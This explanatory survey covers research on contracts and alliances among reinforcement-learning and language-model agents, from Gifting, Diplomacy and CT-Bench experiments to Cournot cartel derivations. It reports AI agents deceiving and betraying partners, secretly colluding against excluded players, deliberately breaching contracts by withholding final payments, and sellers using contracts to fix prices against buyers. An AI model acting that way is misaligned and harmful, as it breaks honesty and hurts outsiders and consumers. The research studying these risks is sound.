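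If everyone always discards, all three finish with no chips and get ⅓ each. If Red and Blue exchange even one chip, they finish ahead of Yellow and get ½ each. But suppose Red gives its last chip to Blue, and Blue still has one chip to play. Blue gets ½ by giving that chip to Red and 1 by discarding it, so it discards. Red therefore does better not to give Blue its chip, and discarding throughout is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Yellow gets nothing once Red's chip reaches Blue, whether or not Blue gives one back, so Yellow gets its ⅓ only if the other two distrust each other.

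Three ordinary reinforcement learners quickly learned to discard everything and ended in a three-way draw. The researchers then replaced one of them with a bot that copied another player's gifts. That player learned to give to the bot, and the two shut out the third. So a learner could take advantage of a reliable partner, even though the three hadn't learned to be reliable partners themselves.

### Contracts that bind the next move

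Hughes and colleagues next added a contract channel. At every step, each agent can either offer nothing or name a partner, the action it wants from that partner and the action it promises in return. If two agents submit matching offers, they enter an action-binding contract, which the environment enforces by masking every action except the one each agent promised.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects to reward-transfer contracts because changing agents' incentives directly may not be feasible. Binding agents to an action also takes a lot of control, since someone must be able to stop them from taking any other action.

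The agents learned to make offers and play the game at the same time, and they got no reward for signing itself. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two consistently reached a two-way draw. Each signatory's reward rose from ⅓ to ½, and the left-out player's fell from ⅓ to 0. The pair learned to make matching offers even though neither was assigned the role of proposer. However, the game was small and had few possible contracts to search through.

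When all three agents could sign contracts, they competed to be one of the two signatories. They signed more contracts and discarded fewer chips as training went on, while their rewards fluctuated. In 50 games played after training, agents that signed more gifting contracts also collected more chips, as expected, since these contracts deliver chips.

Contracts raise the flow of chips from zero, and the researchers compare this flow to economic output, though they warn that the model is only a toy. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because moving chips between agents doesn't increase the prize, which stays at 1, so the three agents still average ⅓. Contracts gave two agents an advantage over a third who had no access to them, but once all three had access, contracts could only change who won.

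### Contracts backed by a penalty

Masking actions is a heavy-handed way to enforce a contract, so Hughes and colleagues also tried a version closer to contract law. An agent that signs has six steps to take the promised action. If it fails, it loses 1 unit of reward, the value of an outright win. The partner doesn't receive this amount, so the penalty reduces the total reward.

Agents that start from scratch learn never to sign such contracts. A new agent acts roughly at random. If it chooses evenly among its three moves (discard, or give to either opponent) and gets two turns before the deadline, it misses the promised move with probability ⅔ × ⅔, or about 44%. It then loses 0.44 on average by signing, which is more than the ⅓ it gets from a three-way draw, and loses nothing by refusing. The agent therefore stops signing contracts before it can play well enough to keep them.

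The solution was to force agents to sign some contracts during training. At each step, the environment searched for two agents without a current contract, picked a random contract for them, and made each propose it with a probability of at least one half. The agents were bound by these contracts, so they learned to fulfil them and then learned that signing could benefit them. MOCA avoids the same obstacle by imposing contracts in its first phase. The researchers measured results in separate games without forced signing.

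The agents first signed contracts to discard, which were easy to keep because they were discarding anyway. Later they discovered contracts to exchange gifts, and pairs began to share the prize while the third player got nothing. The agents gave fewer chips than under the action mask, probably because partners sometimes broke their promises.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) trained four identical simulated countries that could promise one another to cut methane emissions and incurred a penalty for falling short. They report that a larger penalty isn't always better.

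| Penalty | Total reward (range over three runs) | What happened to commitments |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | Nothing enforced them |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | Countries broke 5 to 15 of 69 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | Countries kept them all |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | Countries kept them all but avoided ambitious ones |

In principle, a country that always keeps its word shouldn't mind how large the penalty is. The avoidance may therefore be another training problem, in which agents break ambitious promises by accident early on and learn not to make them. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and with only three runs per setting, the differences between penalty levels are also uncertain.

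These agreements were between pairs of countries, as in Gifting, but they affected outsiders in the opposite way. When two countries cut their emissions, the other two also get a cooler climate. So whether outsiders gain or lose depends on what the signatories promise to do.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a much larger test. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, each trying to control most of the supply centres. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so allies can take territory that neither could take alone. The players negotiate, then all move at the same time.

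Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave agents that already played well without talking a procedure for making two-party agreements about the next turn. They tried two kinds of contract. Under a peace pact, neither player attacks the other's territory or helps anyone else attack it. The other, more detailed kind fixes every move both players will make.

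To choose a detailed contract, the agents simulate how the game might continue under many possible deals and look for one that benefits both sides. They rank deals by the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two players' gains over having no deal. Suppose two players have a 10% and a 20% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises these chances to 14% and 22% scores 4 × 2 = 8, and one that raises them to 13% and 23% scores 3 × 3 = 9, so they prefer the more even split. Either contract raises the pair's combined chance of winning by six percentage points. If every game has a winner, those points come from the other five players, whose losses don't enter the calculation.

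Outside options work differently here than in the reward-transfer theorem. A player who turns down a deal might sign one with someone else, so the procedure estimates what each side could get from its best alternative partner. This lets a player whom several others want as an ally hold out for better terms, but it doesn't protect a player nobody needs.

Negotiators with binding agreements won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when they used detailed contracts, and up to 1.56 times as often when they used peace pacts. The agents were otherwise identical, and each comparison covered 10,000 games, so the advantage came from the agreements. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. At a ratio of 2.49, a lone silent player facing six negotiators would win about 6% of games, compared with 14% if all seven played on equal terms.

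#### When players can break their word

Agreements aren't binding under the real rules of Diplomacy, so the researchers also introduced agents that could break them. One type ignored its contracts when choosing a move. A more calculating type assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best move in response. It won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators, and the players it harmed were parties to the agreement rather than players left out of it.

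The researchers then tried two defences. Some agents refused to deal again with anyone who had broken an agreement. Others punished the offender by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the offender's. When most players punished offenders, the calculating agents won less often than the honest ones.

The researchers tuned an agent to choose the best moment to betray six punishers. It waited until it had much to gain and the others had little power left to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than the punishers. In games where it broke a peace pact, it did so on turn 82 on average, and those games lasted about 101 turns.

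Punishment can therefore replace most of the binding force of a contract. But it leaves the punisher worse off, and an agent that kept learning might stop punishing. The researchers found that their population was only close to an equilibrium. The experiment also doesn't show that agents would discover these strategies on their own, since the researchers designed the negotiation and punishment procedures and held the underlying playing skill fixed.

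This success is bad for a silent player. Punishers treat honest partners exactly as the original negotiators do, so they keep the advantage over anyone outside their agreements. When the signatories are more honest with each other, their alliance against the outsider is more effective.

### Alliances between language models

Language models negotiate in ordinary language, usually with no way to make their promises binding, and they often break them. *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey, reports that even CICERO, a 2022 Diplomacy system that Meta tried to make honest, betrayed allies when the alliances no longer helped it win.

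*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four general-purpose models over eight games each, using another language model to judge which promises were kept. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They broke promises to support another player or join an attack about 60% to 78% of the time, and promises to stay neutral much less often. Some of this was probably incompetence rather than betrayal, because the study counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models it benchmarked often gave orders that the game rejected as invalid.

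Players can be worse off when they are left out of agreements, even unreliable ones. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a four-player conquest game inspired by *Risk*, with private negotiations and no enforcement. Language-model agents kept about 70% of their agreements. From the same 162 starting positions, an agent's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% when the researchers barred it from negotiating. Telling an agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%, so the other models were easy to exploit. However, the instructions suggested forming alliances and called the negotiation tool "collude", so the alliances weren't spontaneous.

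Excluded players can also become targets. In a transcript from *Agent Island* (2026), an elimination game for language models, a player reviews its pacts before voting. It has agreed not to vote against two opponents and chooses a third, who offered it no such pact and belongs to a bloc that threatens its main ally.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would join a secret alliance. They offered a player in a four-player game either a private channel or secret strategic advice to share with one partner of its choice. The tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, although the offer described the advantage as unfair to the other players.

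The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every such offer. But when the wording was neutral, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the private channel 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it 100% of the time. More recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutral offers. A model's refusal to join an openly unfair alliance is therefore weak protection for outsiders, because whoever proposes the alliance can choose the wording.

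A partner's refusal stopped many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice every time but nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner. Claude declined, and only 3% of these offers led to an alliance.

Once an alliance formed, its members did much better than the other players. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, players lay cards face down and the next player can challenge their claims. In about 74% of their messages, partners with a private channel promised not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game.

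The result in Cleanup, the other game, is more informative because Cleanup isn't zero-sum. Players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, so an alliance could organise the cleaning and leave everyone better off. Instead, the outsiders' scores almost stopped rising while the partners' scores kept rising. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, equality was 0.94 without secret tools, 0.67 with the private channel and 0.79 with the advice. These games used only three random seeds and small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Stronger models might manage the river better, or exclude outsiders more thoroughly.

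### A losing rival and a paying customer

In all of these experiments except Cleanup and the climate simulation, one side wins at another's expense. The harm to outsiders there follows from the rules, and the experiments show that agents can find and carry out the agreements that cause it. In a market, the total payoff isn't fixed, so two sellers who sign a contract may gain less than their buyers lose.

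Buyers are also in a different position from Yellow in the Gifting game. Yellow has chips and, if it had access to the contract channel, could tempt Red or Blue away with a better offer, whereas a shopper usually has nothing comparable to offer. But sellers need their customers to keep buying, which limits how far they can profitably raise prices, while Red and Blue can take everything from Yellow and lose nothing by it. A rival seller outside the agreement is more like Yellow, but even it may gain, because it can undercut a partial cartel's higher price.

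Theories of coalitions between language models may miss these effects. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) assumes that each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition, not about how the others group themselves. This assumption is reasonable for teams working on separate tasks, but it fails in Gifting because Yellow's reward drops from ⅓ to 0 when Red and Blue join forces, even though Yellow is still in a coalition of one.

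## Can language-model agents write contracts that work?

The reinforcement learners that signed reward-transfer contracts only had to agree on an amount, because a designer had already chosen which events would trigger a payment. Language models can draft the terms themselves and argue for them in ordinary language, so they can also fail in more ways. The terms may not make cooperation worthwhile, the other agents may reject them, and a signatory may break the contract if nothing enforces it.

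In an early test in 2023, *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues extended Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, to several players and added a mechanism for making and judging contracts. In one transcript, two agents called Gizmo and Glitch discuss how to share the emeralds from a mining task. Glitch proposes that Gizmo transfer 11 emeralds at the end, which would leave Gizmo with 37 and Glitch with 41. Gizmo agrees because Glitch will do the extra work of mining diamonds. Yocum and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary evidence that contracts help. Gizmo also accepts a smaller share out of fairness, which makes it a poor guide to the behavior of agents told to look after themselves, like those in the later studies.

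### Proposing, voting and signing

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other ways to sustain cooperation, using the benchmark on which most models defected without such help. It includes the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The prompts call the actions A0, A1 and so on, which makes it harder for a model to recall a textbook strategy. There are six entrants but only five models, because Gemini 3 Flash plays both with and without reasoning.

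A game with contracts has four steps:

1. Each model proposes a contract, which consists of one whole number for each action. A positive number is what a player who takes that action receives from the others, and a negative number is what it pays them.
2. The models see all the proposals and approve as many as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Each model decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all of them sign.
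4. The models play the game once, with the payments added to their points.

The benchmark's prisoner's dilemma adds 3 to every payoff in the prison game. Mutual cooperation yields 2 each, mutual defection yields 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. A contract that awards 2 for cooperating and nothing for defecting works like the fine of 1.5 in the prison game. Under this contract, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

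The table gives the average payoff over all four games and every match-up of models. Payoffs are scaled so that players get 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | New partners each round, with a record of their past play | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
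| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | A mediator that acts for those who opt in | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Payments that everyone has signed | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts clearly beat reputation, but their lead over mediation is not much larger than the margins of error. That lead also comes mainly from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to hand their decision to a mediator when they would have gained from it. The same two models had trouble with contracts in the stag hunt, a fifth game that Tewolde and colleagues used as a check. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, so the players only need to coordinate. Contracts were the only mechanism that didn't solve this problem for the two models. Contracts may be hard for weak models to reason about.

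The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users who switch to whichever model earns the most. All the models start with equal shares of the population, and the better earners gain share in each of 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this selection removes the more cooperative models and lowers the average payoff. With contracts, it removes the models that handle them badly, and the average rises to almost 1. The models don't learn in this simulation, but the result is still reassuring for anyone who wants the players to cooperate, because competition for higher earnings doesn't undermine the contracts.

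Signing contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than the 1 it would get if everyone cooperated. A model can exceed 1 by collecting payments from its partners or by exploiting them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In the public-goods game it earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, although the margin of error is 0.62. Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes overly nice.

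### One good proposal is usually enough

Most of the proposed contracts would have worked. Cooperating was at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players did, under 94% of the contracts in the public-goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeding 83% of the time and the other models between 50% and 67%.

The size of the payment needed may explain part of the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract only has to outweigh a gain of 1 point from defecting. In the trust game, the player who receives the investment gets 10 points by sharing the returns and 20 by keeping them, so the contract has to outweigh a gain of 10. A model that proposes a modest payment by default will write a contract that fails.

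Bad proposals do little harm because the models vote on them. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, though contracts in the trust game again did worse. When a contract won, all the players signed it at an even higher rate. A group therefore needs only one member that can design a good contract, if the others recognise it as good.

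#### Why the bad equilibrium survives

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four kinds of mechanism can support cooperation. Take any single-move game, a Nash equilibrium of that game, and another outcome that every player prefers to the equilibrium. The players can then reach the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with the mechanism. (Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation needs a full record of past play.)

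For contracts, the proof generalises the payment of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the contract, each player who does its part in the better outcome collects an amount M from every other player. If everyone complies, the payments cancel. A player who doesn't comply collects nothing and still has to pay those who do, so a large enough M makes complying the best action whatever the others do. All the players plan to propose this contract, approve only this contract and sign it if it wins. If another contract wins, they refuse it and play the original equilibrium. No player can gain by being the only one to deviate from this plan.

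The same rules also support an equilibrium in which every player refuses every contract and defects. If the others refuse, one player's signature can't bring a contract into force, so that player gains nothing by signing. Without a contract, defecting is the best action, as in the original game. Neither choice involves an empty threat, so subgame perfection doesn't rule out this equilibrium.

Requiring everyone to sign a contract protects players from the one-sided promises that fail in Jackson and Wilkie's analysis, but it also means that players can all refuse a good contract because each expects another to refuse. The theorem of Haupt and colleagues avoids this problem by having a single proposer. With two players, the other player's answer alone then decides whether the contract takes effect, so that player can't justify refusing a good offer by expecting someone else to refuse it.

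In practice the models seldom got stuck this way. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and the best reply to what the other players would do. A selfish model has no reason to refuse a good contract if it thinks the others have any chance of signing. But the theorem doesn't predict this success, and agents that expected refusals could remain stuck.

### A board game with three kinds of contract

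The contracts in CoopEval are short lists of numbers that take effect at once. But agreements often cover a series of steps, and one side may have to deliver before the other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) presents CT-Bench, a board game built around this problem.

Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. Entering a tile costs a chip of the tile's colour. Red has 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue has 14 blue chips and 2 green ones. The start and the goal are green, and seven of the other tiles are red and seven are blue. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't earns nothing. The shortest route takes six moves and leaves 10 of the 16 chips, so a player can finish with 20 + 50 = 70 points and the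 pair with 140.

The 80 boards are of three types. On the 20 independent boards, each player can finish alone. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version of the game, a player can promise to pay for some of the other player's future moves but can later break the promise. Once a player has crossed the tiles it needed help with, it has nothing more to gain from helping its partner. Each model's prompt also includes instructions to be selfish and to cooperate only if it strictly benefits.

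Before the first move, the players can negotiate for up to eight turns and sign one of three kinds of contract, depending on the version:

- **Coded trading.** The players agree which tiles each will pay for. A separate language model, the judge, turns their conversation into a structured list that both must confirm. The game then transfers the chips automatically, and a player that can't supply a promised chip scores 0.
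- **Natural-language trading.** The players negotiate over the same kind of terms, but nobody turns them into a list. At each move, the judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that tile.
- **Coded points.** Each player can promise the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal. The game makes the transfer at the end.

Both trading contracts are action-binding, since they commit the players to hand over chips. The points contract is a simple reward-transfer contract.

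Wyse and colleagues ran six models, each playing against a copy of itself. The table shows the combined reward as a share of 140 points and how often both players reached the goal, averaged over all boards.

| Contract | Combined reward | Both players finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% |
| Natural-language trading | 0.75 | 57% |
| Coded points | 0.78 | 62% |
| Coded trading | 0.89 | 79% |

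#### Why ordinary language did worse

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% with coded trading contracts, but in only 46% with natural-language ones. The two kinds of contract were about equally generous, and players used each to cover about 2.6 tiles per game. The players needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to arrange some further help during play.

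Players with natural-language contracts proposed only 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with 3.0 under coded contracts, and their partners accepted half of them in both cases. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract in its reasoning 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% with coded ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too much on incomplete contracts. A coded contract lists every tile it covers, which may make a missing tile easier to notice.

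Drafting was difficult for the models in either format. In a sample negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red first offers to give a red chip for a blue tile. Blue points out the mistake but wrongly claims that it could finish alone by a longer route. They need two more rounds of corrections to reach terms that cover both routes.

#### Who gains from the contract

Coded trading contracts mostly helped the weaker player, Blue. On asymmetric boards, they raised Blue's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. Selfish bargaining would suggest the opposite, since Blue earns nothing without Red's help and Red makes the first offer. Red could have asked Blue to supply the chips for many of Red's moves in return, which would have saved Red 5 points per chip. Instead, about half of the contracts on these boards assigned the same number of tiles to each side.

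Points contracts were much less even. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player was due to receive any points (74% for the two Qwen models). In one game between copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for its help and offered none in return. Blue countered with 5, and they settled on 18. This was still a good deal for Blue, because reaching the goal is worth about 70 points and it would have earned 0 alone, but the 20-point cap limited what Blue gave up more than its bargaining did.

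Information also affected the split. Red secured a net 12.9 points on asymmetric boards when GPT-4.1 could see the other side's position and chips during negotiation, and 5.1 when it couldn't. The models had this information in the main experiments, so ignorance of their position can't explain why the trading contracts were so even.

Points contracts barely raised the combined reward because they give a player a reason to help but don't force it to. On some boards, one player controls the last tiles before the goal and can refuse to help once its own route is secure. A chip is worth 5 points, so a promise of more than 5 points should be enough to get the last chip. But the players in control still broke their promises at these tiles 21% of the time, compared with 30% without a contract. Some had probably negotiated too small a payment, and others may have miscalculated.

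#### Contracts with an unreliable partner

The models accepted contracts 86% of the time on average, though Haiku 4.5 accepted only 67%. A signed contract was most useful when the partner couldn't be trusted. On the mutually dependent boards, Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the much smaller Qwen-3-30B. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2 points on average. With a coded trading contract, GPT-4.1's score rose to 48.5 and Qwen's rose from 51.5 to 65.2.

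In another version of the game, players swap chips immediately, so have less need to trust each other. Coded trading contracts raised the combined reward there only from 0.81 to 0.84. The small gain fits the idea that contracts help mainly by making promises about later moves credible. Natural-language contracts again did harm, lowering the combined reward on mutually dependent boards from 0.93 to 0.64.

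Most results come from a single game per model, board and contract type. Wyse and colleagues repeated the GPT-4.1 games five times and found the same ranking of contract types, although results varied more for natural-language contracts than for coded ones.

### Language models as judges of the terms

A contract in ordinary language needs a judge to decide what it means. In CT-Bench, the judge was Qwen-3-235B, which was also one of the players. Of 1,155 moves the judge approved under natural-language contracts, only three were wrong, each because it confused a tile with one nearby. The check didn't include refused moves, so it would miss any cases where the judge refused a move that the contract covered. Such errors would hurt natural-language contracts in particular.

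*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* instead uses its interpreter, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to translate each finished contract into prices, delivery dates, payments and a few optional clauses, so that the researchers can calculate what the contract is worth. A manual check found no errors in the translations, but the contracts were easy to translate because the negotiators had left out all the optional clauses.

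Neither test gave the players a reason to mislead the judge. An agent with something to gain could word a contract term ambiguously and later argue for the reading that suits it. Making transfers automatic for an agreed list of events removes most of that risk, but only for events that someone thought to list.

### Newer models without enforcement

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, from August 2026, tested stronger models than these two studies did: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its setting is also longer and less certain. A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract covering 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Only the caterer knows how ingredient prices may change or how much stock may spoil, and nothing forces either side to keep the agreement.

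The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 85% of the contracts would leave both sides better off than no deal if both complied. Results were much worse when prices and deliveries were very uncertain. In one such environment, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that starts with a high demand and gradually lowers it found better contracts than the models did.

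A clause that says what happens when a delivery falls short would help in such conditions. The models included one only when a prompt encouraged them to, and those clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

To test separately whether the models would keep to a contract, the researchers used 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that complied until the model broke the terms. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. It finished with an average of 366, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract. The lowest rate was 16%, for Gemini 3.6 Flash as a supplier. Breaches were no less common when contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficulty wasn't the main cause.

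The models were instructed to maximise their own return, and withholding the last payment is the selfish choice in a game that ends there. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the breach rate to between 3% and 13%. The models also earned less, so a profit-seeking user has a reason to leave such instructions out.

### Games without outsiders

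All the players in these experiments are signatories, so the results don't show what happens to agents left out of a contract. The largest group, in the public-goods game, had three players, so the results also don't show whether contracts would hold among many agents or whether some agents would contract with each other against the rest. Wyse and colleagues leave collusion and coalitions among more than two players to future work, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude at the expense of others.

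One of the games, the traveller's dilemma, already resembles a market. The two sellers' payoffs add up to twice the lower price, and contract payments between them cancel out, so the average payoff equals the average lower price. That price was $2.19 without any mechanism, close to the minimum of $2. With contracts it rose to $4.13, and after selection for higher earnings it reached the maximum of $5.

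The prompts described a choice between the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and never mentioned prices, sellers or customers, so nothing in them indicated that the contracts might hurt anyone. The models might have refused to sign if the prompts had made clear that they were fixing prices. The payoffs alone were enough for selfish models to write, choose and sign contracts that undid most of the effect of competition on the price.

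## What would the same contracts do among competing sellers?

The traveller's dilemma has no buyers whose losses could be measured. A market model with a demand curve makes those losses measurable and shows what the theorem on reward-transfer contracts implies in a market. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* defines welfare as the sum of the players' rewards, so "socially optimal" means the highest total reward for whoever the designer has included as a player.

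A designer can treat buyers as part of the environment instead of as players, with a rule that turns quantities into a price, much as the regrowth of fish is part of the environment for the boats. The sellers are then the only players, and their joint optimum is the outcome with the highest total profit, which is what a monopolist would choose.

### Two sellers sign a contract

The following example is a derivation, not an experimental result. It applies the theorem to the Cournot model, a standard model of competition in which each seller chooses how much to sell and the total quantity determines the price.

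Suppose two sellers have no costs and the price is 120 minus the total quantity. If one sells 40, the other earns (80 − q) × q by selling q, and earns the most when q is also 40. Without a contract, each therefore sells 40 at a price of 40 and earns 1,600.

The sellers would earn more by selling 60 in total at a price of 60, which brings in 3,600. But a non-binding promise to sell 30 each wouldn't hold in a single round, because if one seller keeps it, the other does best by selling 45. The price is then 45, so the seller that broke its promise earns 2,025 instead of 1,800, and its rival earns 1,350.

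Suppose they sign a contract under which a seller pays its rival 30 for every unit it sells beyond its first 30. A seller that sells 45 owes 450 and keeps 1,575. A charge of 30 is just large enough to deter extra sales, because when the rival sells 30, the first unit above 30 adds slightly less than 30 to a seller's own profit.

Selling 30 each is the only equilibrium under this contract. No seller ever wants to sell more than 45, and a seller's best quantity is 30 whenever its rival sells between 30 and 60. If the rival sold less than 30, the seller would sell between 30 and 45, but the rival's best reply to that is 30.

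The price rises to 60 and each seller earns 1,800. Neither seller pays the other, because neither sells more than 30. An authority that looked only for payments between the sellers would therefore find none. A proposer could also demand 200 from its rival on signing. It would then earn 2,000 and leave its rival with 1,600, which is what the rival would earn without a contract.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay. Here it is half the square of the total quantity, so it falls from 3,200 to 1,800. Buyers pay 20 more for each of the 60 units they still buy, which costs them 1,200, and they lose another 200 because they buy 20 fewer units. Sellers gain 400, so buyers and sellers together lose 1,000.

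By the theorem, if the sellers can write any contract and one of them proposes, they sell 60 in total in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The size of the harm depends on what they would do without a contract. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reports that language-model sellers often keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, so a contract between such sellers would raise prices less.

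### Giving the buyers a veto

The theorem predicts the opposite outcome if the buyers are also a player. Suppose one agent represents all of them, its reward is consumer surplus, and no contract takes effect unless it signs. The total reward is now profit plus consumer surplus, which is highest when the sellers supply 120 units at a price of 0. (The price is 0 because production costs nothing. With costs, it would equal the cost of the last unit.)

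The sellers won't give their goods away, since each can earn 1,600 by refusing. The buyers therefore have to pay them a lump sum of at least 3,200 in total. The goods are worth 7,200 to the buyers, who are left with up to 4,000, compared with 3,200 without a contract.

| | Total quantity | Price | Sellers' total | Buyers' total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
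| Only the sellers sign | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Buyers must also sign | 120 | 0 | 3,200 to 4,000 | 3,200 to 4,000 | 7,200 |

The proposer again takes the whole gain, which is 800 here. If a seller proposes, the buyers' veto protects them from loss but doesn't give them a share of the gain. They get free goods but pay 4,000 for the deal, so they end up with the same 3,200 as before.

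Even that protection depends on what happens after a refusal. In the theorem, a refusal returns everyone to the original game, where the sellers compete. If the two sellers could instead still sign a contract with each other, the buyers would expect only 1,800 after refusing, and a seller could offer them a deal worth just that. The price would still be 0 and the total still 7,200, but the buyers would be as badly off as under the cartel. The veto protects the buyers only if it covers every contract between the sellers.

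It is also optimistic to assume that one agent can represent all buyers, because thousands of separate customers would each have a reason to let others pay the lump sum or to hold out for a better deal.

### When promises work without consent

Sellers might not need a joint contract. Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000), an early version of their work on one-sided promises, applies the idea to two sellers. Each seller commits to payments on its own, and then both choose quantities or prices.

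In the Cournot market, such promises can't support the monopoly outcome. With the numbers above, a seller could commit to selling 72 units and pay its rival 576 to sell nothing. The price would be 48, and the seller would keep 72 × 48 − 576 = 2,880. Both sellers can try this, so each would need to expect at least 2,880 to refrain, but together they can earn at most 3,600. The competitive outcome is also unstable, since each seller earns only 1,600 there. The theory rules out a stable cartel but doesn't predict the price that would result.

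The result reverses when sellers compete on price. In the Bertrand model, all buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers with equal prices split the market. Competition drives the price down to cost, which is 0 here. But suppose each seller promises to pay the other 1,800, half the monopoly profit, if it charges less than 60. A seller that undercuts the other earns almost 3,600 but owes 1,800, so it makes no more than it would by charging 60. Jackson and Wilkie show that neither seller gains by making a different promise. Buyers would lose far more than in the Cournot market, because their surplus would fall from 7,200 to 1,800.

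A third seller also makes one-sided promises more dangerous to buyers, although economists usually expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows. With two sellers, one can promise to pay its rival a large sum M if it oversells, but the rival can cancel the promise by offering to return the money. With three, a seller can promise M to each of the other two, and a rival that wants to cancel both promises has to pay 2M while receiving only M. Jackson and Wilkie show that the monopoly outcome is then an equilibrium in a symmetric Cournot market. Two sellers can achieve the same outcome by having a third party with no stake in the market hold their deposits.

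Competition remains an equilibrium in these larger markets too, so the result shows only that a cartel is possible. Jackson and Wilkie add that groups of sellers acting together could still undo one another's promises. They also point out that "efficiency" in their Cournot example ignores consumers, so the failure of collusion there is good for society.

Two sellers in the Cournot market can restore their cartel if each can accept or reject the other's payments and their contracts depend on one another. *Efficient equilibrium side contracts* finds that players can reach the largest total payoff under these conditions, which is the monopoly profit when the sellers are the only players. The consent that allows this collusion is also the feature that makes contracts most useful for cooperation.

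### Hidden sales and private costs

The contract with a charge of 30 works only if someone can see how much each seller sells. If the court or platform enforcing the contract sees only the market price, it can infer from a price of 50 that the sellers supplied 70 units instead of 60, but not which of them sold the extra ten.

The contract cannot solve this because its transfers have to sum to zero. Either seller can raise its profit from 1,800 to 2,000 by selling ten extra units. The contract could require seller A to pay seller B whenever the price is 50, but B would then have even more reason to oversell. Whatever the transfers are, at least one seller gains by overselling. In a single round, the same argument rules out every total output below 80, so no zero-sum contract based on the price alone could raise the price above the competitive level of 40.

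Either of two changes would restore the cartel. The sellers could agree to each lose more than 225, the most that either can gain by overselling, whenever the price falls below 60. An outsider would have to collect or destroy the money, so this would no longer be a reward-transfer contract. Alternatively, a marketplace could publish each seller's sales, which would let the original contract work.

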